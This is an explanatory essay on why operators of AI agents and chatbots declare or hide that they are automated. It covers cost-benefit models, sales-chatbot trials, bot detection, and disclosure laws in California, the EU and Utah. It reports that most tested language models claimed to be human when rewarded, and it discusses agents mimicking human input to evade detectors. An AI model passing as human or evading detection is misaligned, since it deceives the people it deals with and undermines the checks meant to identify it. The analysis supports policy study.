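# Incentives for AI agents to declare that they are automated

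## The choice between declaring and concealing

An agent, or bot, is software that acts on a website or platform, or in a conversation, without a person performing each step. Examples include sales chatbots, crawlers that copy web pages for search engines, and newer assistants that shop or book flights through an ordinary browser. Bots now make roughly 57% of all web requests, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*, which cites a figure from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and filters traffic for websites.

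Many laws, contracts, and website and platform policies contain disclosure rules, which require agents to say that they are automated. An agent's operator, the person or company that runs it, can have the agent declare, which means telling a person or a server that it is automated, or conceal, which means passing as a human or an ordinary browser. An agent can often conceal that it is automated without anyone lying. For example, a booking assistant that drives a normal copy of Chrome sends a website the same description of itself that a person's copy would send.

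The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that most of the AI agents surveyed do not, by default, tell users or third parties that they are AI.

### Who decides, and for what audience

The operator usually decides whether an agent declares that it is automated. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website chooses whether to label it, and a company that runs a crawler chooses the name the crawler sends to websites. The developer of the underlying model, which may be a different company, also has some influence. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) sort the means of disclosure by who is responsible for them. Whoever deploys the system is responsible for a label in a chat window or a recorded notice at the start of a call, and can leave it out. For watermarks and similar marks of origin, a developer must embed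 them and a platform must check them. The model itself generates the answer to "are you a human?", so a developer can try to train it to answer honestly.

In conversation, a model may declare or conceal that it is automated without being instructed to do either. Wynne tested eight flagship language models in *Is This a Bot?*, and seven claimed to be human by default when the task rewarded it. All eight complied when an operator explicitly told them to conceal that they were automated. The operator's decision therefore prevails when there is one, but if the operator never considers the question, the model may still claim to be human.

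A declaration can go to a person or to a server. A person who reads or hears it may trust the agent less or end the conversation. A server receives an internet address, a line of text that names the software and, lately, sometimes a cryptographic signature, and it applies whatever rule its owner has set. An agent can be open with one audience and hidden from the other. The user of a shopping assistant knows that it is software, while the shop's server may treat it as just another browser.

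### Automated, whose, and what for

"Identify yourself" can mean at least three things. An agent can state that it is automated. It can state whose agent it is. And it can state what it has come for. Romm and Hufnagel, in *To build a better Internet in the age of AI*, draw a similar line in the principles they propose for AI bots on behalf of Cloudflare, where they ask for a bot's identity, the legal entity responsible for it and the purpose of its visits. (Cloudflare sells tools that block bots or charge them for access, so it has a commercial interest in all three.)

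The crawlers that Romm and Hufnagel describe differ in whether they identify themselves and whether they serve a single purpose. OpenAI's GPTBot gives its name, uses addresses that OpenAI publishes, and has the stated purpose of gathering training material. Google's crawler identifies itself just as openly, but one visit feeds both the search index and the AI summaries that appear above the results, so a site owner who wants to appear in search has to accept the summaries too. xAI's bot did not identify itself at all when Romm and Hufnagel wrote.

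Each of these statements can disadvantage an operator in a different way. Under the defaults in Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026), domains that joined from 15 September 2026 block agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements but admit search crawlers. If a search crawler and a shopping agent both declare that they are automated, only the shopping agent is blocked from those pages, because of its purpose. Its operator therefore has a reason to misstate that purpose while telling the truth about everything else.

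Gausen and colleagues argue that people who do not realise they are talking to a machine may share things they would otherwise keep private, trust its advice too much or fall for a fraud. Websites have more practical reasons for wanting to know whether a visitor is automated. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, a draft for the engineers who write internet standards, lists several, and a good number of them do not require the bot's name. A site that receives too many requests needs to stop them, whoever sends them. A site that wants to count its human readers only needs to know which visitors are automated. A site can also charge for access without knowing a bot's name. It does need names to admit or refuse particular bots, and usually to serve different content to different bots. The draft had no formal standing and expired in October 2026, but its list is still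 useful.

Some operators have honest reasons not to identify their bots. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) give the examples of a bot that monitors housing or employment sites for discrimination, one that compares prices across shops, and one that tracks law enforcement activity on government sites. Each serves the public, but the site it visits might want to block it by name. They propose a credential that proves a recognised body has vetted the bot but doesn't reveal which bot it is. The site would then be unable to keep lists of individual bots or audit any one of them.

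This credential protects an operator who is willing to disclose that its agent is automated but not who operates it. It does less for someone testing a site for discrimination, because the site can still show bots different content from what it shows people. Nottingham notes that some sites already withhold commercially sensitive information, such as prices, from bots. A discrimination test is worthless if the site can identify the tester, so even declaring only that the agent is automated defeats the test's purpose.

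### The operator's choice as an inequality

Suppose an operator can send an agent that declares, send one that conceals, or stay away. Five quantities matter:

- D, the value to the operator of acting openly;
- H, the value of acting undetected;
- q, the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone finds a concealed agent out;
- F, the penalty when that happens, which may be a fine but also a lawsuit or a closed account;
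- c, the cost of concealment, meaning what the operator spends on staying hidden.

Assume that a caught agent earns nothing. A concealed agent then brings in H with probability 1 − q, costs F with probability q, and costs c in either case. Declaring is the best choice when

D ≥ (1 − q)H − qF − c

and when D is also at least the value of staying away. The second condition is easy to forget. If the operator could license the same data elsewhere, on terms worth 50, then an open visit worth 40 will not happen however large the fine for hiding.

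If H = 100, D = 40, q = 20% and c = 0, concealing with no fine is worth 80 on average, twice as much as declaring. Each unit of fine lowers that average by a fifth of a unit, because the operator pays the fine one time in five. The fine has to reach 200 to bring the average down to 40. The table shows this case and four variations, all with H = 100.

| Value of declaring (D) | Detection probability (q) | Cost of concealment (c) | Smallest sufficient fine (F) |
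|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 0 | 200 |
| 40 | 5% | 0 | 1,100 |
| 0 (sites block declared agents) | 20% | 0 | 400 |
| 85 | 20% | 0 | none needed |
| 40 | 20% | 15 | 125 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Weak detection makes concealment more attractive because the concealed agent keeps its earnings more often and pays the fine less often. When q drops to a quarter of its former level, the fine has to grow more than fivefold to compensate.

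The other lesson is easier to see after moving the terms around:

H − D ≤ q(H + F) + c

The left side is what the operator gives up by declaring its agent, and the right side is the expected loss from concealing it. A penalty for concealment raises the right side and encourages operators to declare. Blocks, fees and customers who hang up on declared agents raise the left side and encourage operators to conceal. A website that blocks declared bots therefore undoes part of the effect of a law that fines hidden ones, even if both are meant to be tough on bots. Offsetting each one-unit reduction in D requires raising the fine by five units when the probability of detection is 20%, and by twenty units when it is 5%.

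Where D is zero, as in the third row of the table, a fine above 400 makes concealment unprofitable, but declaring still earns nothing. The operator therefore has no reason to send an agent to the website. That may suit the website, but the disclosure rule then keeps the agent away without producing any disclosures.

Often there is no fine either (F = 0), because a site that detects a hidden agent usually just refuses to serve it. With D = 40 and free concealment, detection would then have to succeed 60% of the time before declaring became the better choice. If the site also refuses declared agents, concealment is better unless detection is certain. One of the emails that the security researcher Schneier published in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026) describes this situation from the agent's side. The sender said it was an autonomous AI agent with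 24 hours to earn a few dollars online. It reported that it opened every post by stating that it was an AI, but that sites treated it no differently from a silent scraper. "Declared and undeclared draw the same 403", it wrote, referring to the code a server returns when it refuses a request. Schneier acknowledged in the comments that a person might have written the email. The complaint would be valid either way, because a bot gains nothing by declaring itself to a filter that blocks all automation.

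The inequality is crude. A crawler caught halfway through keeps what it has already copied, so it loses less from detection than the formula implies. The detection probability also has to cover the same period of activity as the other quantities: a 5% chance of discovery per visit becomes about 51% over fourteen visits, if the chances are independent. And D and H are fixed in the inequality, although in reality they change with what everyone else does. Economists have built richer models, such as the one in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026), in which a platform sets its penalties while creators decide whether to disclose their use of AI.

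### What detection costs humans

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) gives some evidence of how large q is in practice. The researchers built a website, had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on it, and trained a classifier on the traces. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents. The classifier caught all seven, mainly from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields directly, and those that pressed keys did so a few milliseconds apart, far faster and more evenly than any student. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows shortcut.

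One in seven is a share of products, not a 14% chance of detection for each operator. For the operator of any one product, that chance may be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on which detector a site has installed. The classifier's near-perfect score may also not hold for other agents, since it was trained on these same ones, and Wang and colleagues expect that later agents may behave more like people. Teaching an agent to hesitate and mistype takes effort (c in the inequality), but probably not much.

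A site can raise q with the detector it already has by treating weaker signs of automation as proof, but it will then flag more humans too. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) describes a filter that looks for contradictions in what a browser reports about itself. In a test on real people, students were given a private web address, and the filter passed 96.84% of the 2,206 requests. It mistook the other 70 or so for bots, probably because some students had been altering what their browsers reported. At the same rate, a site with a million human requests a day would wrongly flag about 32,000 of them.

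These mistakes affect some people more than others. TechRadar's *Cloudflare admits security tool is blocking some challenger browsers* reports that Cloudflare has admitted to shutting out people who use minor browsers such as Pale Moon and SeaMonkey, and Cloudflare's *Supported browsers* warns that ad blockers, privacy extensions and VPNs can interfere with its checks. Human behaviour is also becoming more like what detectors look for. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) mentions people who use screen readers, employees behind a company proxy and executives whose browsers summarise the news.

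Being mistaken for a bot can have serious consequences. On 28 November 2026 Google suspended the account of Noah Dunnagan, a software engineer, apparently because its systems classified the account as a bot's. El Khyat (2026), in *Google mistook a developer for a bot and locked him out*, describes this as losing one's emails, photos and documents overnight. Google soon restored access and expanded its verification by text message, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). Most people in Dunnagan's position cannot count on the press coverage his case drew. Accusations between users also do damage. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner found in 2024 that people on Twitter increasingly call others bots to discredit and dehumanise them in political arguments. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) cites this result alongside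 evidence that humans are poor at recognising automated accounts.

The operator's inequality leaves out this harm because the operator does not bear it, but it matters a good deal to whoever has to choose between the levers. In the first row of the table, the fine needed to make declaring worthwhile was 200. The site can reduce that to 100 in two ways. It can catch three in ten concealed agents instead of two, but with the same detector, more of its human visitors will have to prove that they are human. Or it can let declared agents do more, so that an open visit is worth 60 instead of 40, which does not require flagging anyone.

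## Sales chatbots that say they are machines: what declaring costs

In a sales call, the cost of declaring is the business an operator loses because the customer knows the caller is a machine. Researchers can measure this loss by having the same software tell some customers that it is a machine and not tell others. The difference in results is the gap between H and D.

The findings vary widely. In one trial, declaring that the chatbot was a machine reduced sales by four-fifths. In another, it reduced responses by about a tenth. Some recent agents that always declare themselves do as well as human staff, or better.

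### Two experiments from 2019

Luo, Tong and colleagues ran the best-known trial, reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019). They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a loan-renewal sales call from either a human worker or a chatbot. Two of the six groups spoke to people, one to proficient workers and the other to inexperienced ones. The other four spoke to a chatbot that declared that it was a machine at the start of the call, after the conversation, after the purchase, or never, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

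The chatbot that never declared itself sold as much as the proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When it declared itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, so it sold slightly less than the inexperienced workers. For every 100 sales by the undeclared chatbot, the inexperienced workers made about 25 and the declared chatbot made about 20.

Customers hanging up does not explain the drop. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, had shorter calls, and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though a bot that did not disclose that it was a machine had performed as well as the company's good salespeople.

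This effect was measured with a chatbot that predates today's language models and could only hold a highly structured conversation, so current chatbots may produce an effect of a different size. Customers with more experience of AI also reacted less strongly, so the effect may have shrunk as more people have gained that experience.

Those customers may have doubted what a machine could know about loans. But people also treated a declared machine worse in a game that required no product knowledge. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds against another person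 or a learning algorithm called S++. They told about half the players the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Some players therefore mistook a bot for a human or a human for a bot, which separates the effect of the label from the effect of how the partner played.

When S++ passed as a human, it got more cooperation than real humans did. When players knew it was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which erased that advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round on, players cooperated less with a supposed bot whatever it had done before, and this did not change over 50 rounds. The algorithm's own learning probably reduced cooperation further, because S++ lowers its target payoff when a partner keeps defecting, and with a lower target it tries less often to establish cooperation.

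To try to remedy this, the researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. These players behaved much like those who had not received the advice.

### Trials with newer agents

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found a much smaller loss than Luo and colleagues did. In the study, a voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers for YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. Declaring at the start of the call that the caller was a machine made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The paper appeared in January 2026, but its manuscript number dates from 2022, so this chatbot is probably older than today's voice models too.

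In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled Human or AI bargained over how to divide points. In rounds that ended in a two-player agreement, players labelled Human earned £0.067 more than those labelled AI (95% confidence interval £0.020 to £0.114). Under one description of the AI players, those labelled Human offered other humans about 3.3 points on average and AI players about 2.4. Players labelled AI were also less generous to AI opponents. The gap in earnings was about the same under a second description, which presented the AI as something a person had delegated to. Agents that also say they are acting for a person may therefore not recover much of what they lose by declaring that they are automated.

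Other recent trials tested agents that told everyone they were automated. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, to an AI voice agent that identified itself as an AI at the start, or to a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

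Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. The AI group was also more likely to start the job and to still be there a month later, and a 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper reports that the people hired were no less productive. The AI group had these better results even though about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to speak to an AI, which was the most visible drawback of declaring in this trial. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* suggests that they may have found it fairer, more standardised and easier to fit into their day.

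*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a language-model sales agent, that Javo's maker ran between May and September 2026. The company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to different versions of the site, some with a sales agent and some without. Every agent introduced itself as "I'm an AI shopping assistant". Twenty of the sites also had human staff answering chats. On those sites, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo bought or booked, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person, and a conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person.

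That comparison counts only visitors who sent at least one message. If someone who dislikes bots saw the label and never opened the chat, the 11.26% would not reflect the lost sale. The company also has an obvious interest in the result. Still, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% over having no agent, and this figure includes visitors who ignored Javo.

Neither the recruitment trial nor the Javo trial had a comparison group that dealt with the same agent without being told it was automated. The trials show that D can be high enough to make a declared agent well worth running, but they can't rule out that an undeclared version would have done even better.

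*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied the prisoner's dilemma with 234 people and the language model GPT-5.2, but here too, nobody played the AI believing it was a person. Without any communication, people cooperated with the AI 49% of the time. A single chat before play raised that to 84%, no lower than with a human partner under the rules that allowed the most communication. S++ could not talk to its partners in this way, which may partly explain why it did so badly once they knew it was a machine.

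Debt collection is the main recent setting in which machines did clearly worse than people. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Better than Human?*, studied a Chinese online lender that randomly assigned some overdue loans to human callers throughout and others to AI callers for the first few days, before people took over. By the fifth day after the due date, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. Human callers then closed most of the gap, but 0.7 points remained a year later. Borrowers were 21% less likely to promise an AI that they would pay, and less likely to keep such a promise.

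These AI callers did not need to declare that they were automated, because borrowers could easily hear that the voice was synthetic. They were also less capable than the human callers, sorting whatever a borrower said into a handful of prepared cases. This difference in skill explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The lender closed the gap within days when an inexperienced human made the first call, but never fully closed it when an AI did.

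### What makes the cost larger or smaller

Luo and colleagues found that declaring late reduced the loss of sales. This is unsurprising, because a customer who learns the truth only after buying makes the same decision as if the chatbot had concealed it. An operator with a legal duty to declare, for instance under California's bot law or Article 50 of the EU AI Act, may not be allowed to delay.

The task seems to matter more than the wording. Job applicants want something from the conversation, whereas a borrower who is behind on payments would rather avoid it. Luo's customers had not asked for a call either. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that being known to be a machine could even be an advantage where people worry about saving face, such as when giving negative feedback, though they did not test this.

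Experiments on written material, where people don't converse with the machine, have also had mixed results. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that consumers responded better to advertisements when they learned that ChatGPT had helped write them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) finds that only some disclosures of AI use in news writing reduce readers' trust. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yin and others in which messages written by AI made people feel heard, but less so once they learned that AI had written them.

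An operator can recover some of the loss by improving the agent. Xu and colleagues added filler words and interjections to the freight chatbot's speech, which made drivers more than 5.6% more likely to respond and over 10% more likely to show interest in an order. This helped even when the bot declared itself. If the two effects on responses combine, a declared bot with filler words still gets about 6% fewer responses than an undeclared bot without them. It is also awkward for a declared machine to say "um", and drivers may well forget the declaration. Making the agent better at its job avoids this problem. In the Javo trial, the specially trained model converted 21.6% more of the visitors who chatted than a general-purpose model with the same label, although a better agent would presumably sell more when undeclared too.

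An operator loses little by declaring that an agent is automated if people have already guessed. Borrowers could tell from the synthetic voice that the debt collectors were machines, so a declaration would have told them nothing new. That situation is becoming rarer. Gausen and colleagues review evidence that people can no longer reliably recognise text written by AI, and they argue that a robotic tone is no longer a dependable sign of AI in speech. Better technology makes both choices more attractive to operators, because a declared agent is more useful than it was in 2019 and an undeclared one is more likely to go undetected. None of the trials above compared the two with a current model in a live sales setting.

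### Declaring or being exposed

Concealment looks less attractive if people punish it when they find out. The best evidence comes from Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, described in Ober (2025), *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that a person had reviewed the AI's output, did not prevent the drop, which occurred even among people who often used AI themselves. Trust fell most when a third party exposed undisclosed AI use.

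These experiments tested people who admit to using AI, not bots that admit to being bots. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) traced the loss of trust to a sense that the person's way of working was unusual, that they were less committed to the job, and that the result was less authentically theirs. A professor who has ChatGPT do the grading can seem lazy, but a shop's chatbot is unlikely to, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots.

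The finding about exposure is more likely to apply to bots, since it is about having hidden something. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy. That depends on how likely exposure is and how much trust it destroys. Suppose disclosure is certain to reduce investors' trust in a firm by 18%, while hiding reduces it only if someone finds out. If that happens one time in five, exposure has to destroy more than 90% of the trust for hiding to be worse on average. If it happens half the time, anything above 36% is enough. Schilke and Reimann also say that the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply with an organisation's policy if it is strictly enforced, for example with AI detectors.

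### The fine that would offset the loss

To see what the measured losses imply for a fine, let H = 100 be the profit from a hidden bot's calls, and assume that profit falls in proportion to sales. In Luo's experiment the declared bot is then worth D = 20.3. Concealment is free (c = 0), because the bot only has to leave out a sentence. With a detection probability of 20%, declaring is the better choice when

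20.3 ≥ 0.8 × 100 − 0.2F

which gives a fine of at least 298.5, or about three times the profit from hiding.

The inequality's assumption that a caught operator earns nothing is reasonable when a customer sees through the bot and hangs up. But if a regulator discovers the practice months later, the company has already made its sales and may keep the money. If it does, the fine has to satisfy qF ≥ H − D. The table gives the smallest sufficient fine under both assumptions. It also gives these fines for the freight chatbot, treating 11% fewer responses as 11% less profit.

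| Trial | Value of declaring (D) | If caught, the operator | Fine at q = 20% | Fine at q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 20.3 | earns nothing | 299 | 1,494 |
| Luo and colleagues | 20.3 | keeps its earnings | 399 | 1,594 |
| Xu and colleagues | 89 | earns nothing | none needed | 120 |
| Xu and colleagues | 89 | keeps its earnings | 55 | 220 |

If a bot that is caught loses the sale, no fine is needed once the chance of detection reaches 11% for the freight bot and almost 80% for the loan bot.

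The operator can also stop using a bot. In 2019 a company that had to declare its loan bot might reasonably have gone back to its proficient workers, who sold about five times as much as the declared bot, though their calls cost more. Javo's customers have much less reason to go back to staff, because the declared agent sells as well as their staff at a fiftieth of the cost. A fine for concealment would probably lead them to keep declaring the agent rather than stop using it.

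## California's bot law and Article 50 of the EU AI Act

California's SB 1001, in force since July 2019, prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to build AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, whatever the system is for.

California's law is hard to enforce, and no enforcement case seems to have become public in more than seven years. A breach of the European duty is much easier to prove, but the duty is only four months old. Neither law does much to address what an operator loses by declaring that its agent is automated.

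### What SB 1001 prohibits

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), a bot is an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. Using one to communicate with someone in California is unlawful if the operator

- intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity,
- does so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and
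- wants to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

A chatbot that calls itself Emily and describes a loan accurately misleads customers about what it is, but arguably not about the content of what it tells them, so it may not meet the second element. A prosecutor could reply that the claim to be Emily is itself content, but on that reading the law would hardly have needed to mention content separately.

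The third element excludes bots that interview job applicants, answer complaints or keep people company, unless they also try to sell something or influence a vote. "Online" means on a public-facing website or app, so the law probably doesn't cover phone calls like those in the loan-renewal trial of Luo and colleagues. California has a separate rule for automatic dialling devices. According to the summary in *AB 410*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a live person has to introduce the call, ask for consent to play the recording and mention it if the recorded voice is artificial.

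SB 1001's prohibition applies to bots "online", including those on a small shop's website. The law defines an "online platform" as a site or app with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, but that threshold matters only for a clause that exempts those platforms' service providers, such as web hosts, from any duty under the law.

An operator who discloses that a bot is automated is not liable under California's bot law, provided that the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot communicates with. But Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots* points out that an organisation that makes this disclosure can still be liable under the state's Unfair Competition Law if its conduct is otherwise unfair or fraudulent.

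### Seven years without a known case

SB 1001 specifies neither a penalty nor an enforcer. According to *Siri, Who Are You* (2018), a note on the statute by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the state attorney general would probably enforce it, perhaps along with local prosecutors. They could use the Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. People deceived by a bot cannot sue under SB 1001 itself, but they may try to base an unfair-competition claim on it.

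The legislature did not expect much enforcement. An Assembly committee estimated that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars. The Association of Business Trial Lawyers (2019) took this to mean less than one full-time attorney's work a year. No enforcement cases are known, though prosecutors may have settled some or sent warnings without publicity.

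The size of the penalty is not the main problem. Suppose a hidden chatbot on a website earns $10 per conversation, and declaring would cut that by 79.7%, as in the loan trial. Hiding then earns the operator an extra $7.97 per conversation. If a court counts each conversation as a violation and the operator keeps what it earned, a 0.32% chance of a $2,500 penalty is enough to make declaring more profitable.

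But the operator pays only if someone notices the bot, a prosecutor takes the case, and the prosecutor proves what the operator intended. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that having to prove intent would make the law harder to use. In the inequality, q is the chance that all three happen. An operator who knows of no case in seven years could reasonably put q below 0.3%, and then even a penalty of $2,500 per conversation is too little.

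### The attempt to widen the law

In 2025, California Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 to extend the duty beyond sales and elections. The bill's sponsor, the National AI Youth Council, called the intent standard outdated. The Assembly committee gave a similar reason in its analysis, writing that legislators in 2018 had worried mainly about commercial and political manipulation, but that generative AI had since made bots hard to recognise in all sorts of conversations.

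A later version of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), covers generative AI bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Anyone who uses such a bot to communicate autonomously would have to ensure that it discloses that it is a bot on first contact, answers truthfully when someone asks, and doesn't otherwise mislead people about being a bot. The bill lists the public prosecutors who could sue and sets a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation.

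That is less than the $2,500 available under the Unfair Competition Law, but a prosecutor would only have to show that the bot had failed to declare itself. Even if the lower penalty had replaced the higher one, the expected penalty would have risen as long as prosecutors can prove intent in fewer than 40% of non-disclosure cases. That seems likely, because companies rarely put an intent to deceive customers in writing.

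AB 410 passed the Assembly in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it "under submission" on 29 August (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025), meaning it did not send the bill on for a vote. In May 2026 the prohibition still had its 2018 wording (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*).

### The duty in Article 50(1)

The current EU text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design and develop AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". An authority doesn't have to prove intent or deception, or that the interaction involved a sale or a vote. The main exception is for cases where a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are interacting with AI. Another covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting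 crime.

A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A shop that has a chatbot built and runs it under its own brand is therefore a provider. A shop that uses a vendor's finished chatbot is a "deployer", and Article 50(1) gives deployers no duty. In that case, the shop would gain the extra sales from hiding the bot, while the vendor would risk the fine. This gives the vendor a reason to make the label hard to remove, which raises the shop's cost of concealment (c in the inequality). Vendors that don't expect enforcement could instead compete for customers by making the label easy to remove.

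People must be told that they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction, so an operator can't wait until after the purchase. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice is usually enough, but riskier uses, such as financial advice and AI companions, probably need reminders. Neither a sentence in the terms and conditions nor calling the bot an "assistant" counts as sufficient disclosure. Providers also have to design the system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, though not every model does this reliably.

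The Commission limits the "obvious" exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. The exception covers a coding assistant that only professional developers can use, but not a helpdesk chatbot on a public website. A robotic voice counts towards obviousness, but the Commission rules out the exception where elderly people or people with disabilities may find the automation less obvious. A European lender therefore probably could not use the exception for debt-collection calls like those that Choi and colleagues studied, since some borrowers are elderly or have disabilities.

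From the operator's side, the exception removes the duty in the cases where declaring costs least.

### Agents that may or may not meet a person

The provider of a general-purpose agent often cannot know whether the agent will interact with a human. A travel agent program might fill in one hotel's booking form and then email another hotel's receptionist. Where the provider can't reliably tell, the Commission wants the agent built and instructed to declare that it is automated whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including someone acting for a company.

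The duty does not cover machine-to-machine exchanges that are not meant to reach a person. An agent that only reads a shop's pages or completes its checkout form probably doesn't have to tell the shop's server that it is automated, because nobody at the shop is interacting with it. The duty does not cover web crawlers for the same reason, and legislators in New York and the US Congress have proposed separate bills for them.

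Under the Commission's guidelines, agents should also disclose the person they are acting for. Article 50(1) itself requires disclosure only that the system is AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so a company could contest a fine for leaving out the person's name.

For some operators, disclosing who they are costs more than disclosing that they use an AI agent. A large property company that buys land through an agent may not mind the seller knowing that software wrote the email, but it will probably pay more if the seller knows who is buying.

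An operator can lawfully avoid the duty to disclose by having employees review the agent's messages and send them as their own. The Commission accepts this only if those employees are the main people in the conversation and properly review what they send. The possibility that a human might step in is not enough. Having a person approve each message would eliminate much of what a sales bot like Javo saves on staff.

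### European fines and who imposes them

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The table shows the maximum fine for three imaginary companies. It assumes that hiding a chatbot earns each company extra profit over a year equal to 0.3% of its turnover, and that the company keeps this profit when an authority catches it.

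| Annual turnover | Extra profit from hiding | Maximum fine | Detection probability at which declaring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million (small company) | €6,000 | €60,000 | 10% |
| €300 million | €900,000 | €15 million | 6% |
| €10 billion | €30 million | €300 million | 10% |

As a share of turnover, the maximum fine is the same for the smallest and largest companies and higher for the one in between. But authorities have to keep fines proportionate and consider, among other things, how serious the breach was and whether the company cooperated. If they impose a tenth of the maximum, declaring is the better choice for the smallest and largest companies only if they are certain of being caught.

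National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

Anyone can complain to an authority about a suspected breach. Complaints raise the detection probability, q, but only for bots that someone suspects, and people are getting worse at recognising them. Authorities can also demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, and these powers may matter more. A company that has left out the label can hardly hide this from an inspector who reads its code, so q depends mostly on how often inspectors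 look.

It is unclear how often that will be. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in March that the Commission's list had a single contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, although the deadline had passed the previous August. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* describes an initial list of about 2,000, so the gaps are not necessarily due to a shortage of authorities. That list may include regulators of data protection, banking, insurance and the justice system, many of which will have more urgent work than checking chatbots for labels.

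### Utah, Maine and the companion chatbot laws

Utah's duty for ordinary sales is much weaker. In 2024 Utah became the first US state to legislate specifically on generative AI, and it narrowed the law a year later, according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*. A business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction now has to declare it only if the customer asks, according to the law firm Orrick. Members of regulated occupations must declare it without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions.

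An operator can therefore legally keep most of the gain from hiding that its agent is automated. If one customer in twenty asks, and those who ask react as the average customer did in the loan trial, an operator that answers honestly loses about 4% of its sales, instead of the almost 80% it would lose by telling everyone. The loss may be smaller still, because people who ask have often guessed already. The duty is also easy to check, because an inspector can pose as a customer and ask.

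The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2025) adds a safe harbour. The state cannot bring an enforcement action for breach of the disclosure duty if the AI clearly discloses what it is at the start of the interaction and throughout it. This protects a business if its chatbot gives a false answer when a customer asks whether it is automated. But the protection is worth only as much as the fines it avoids, so an operator with a negligible chance of being fined gains almost nothing from it and has little reason to give up a large share of its sales in return. The safe harbour makes more sense for businesses that lose little by declaring.

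Utah is stricter about mental health chatbots. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that they must declare that they are automated before the user gets access, again after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks.

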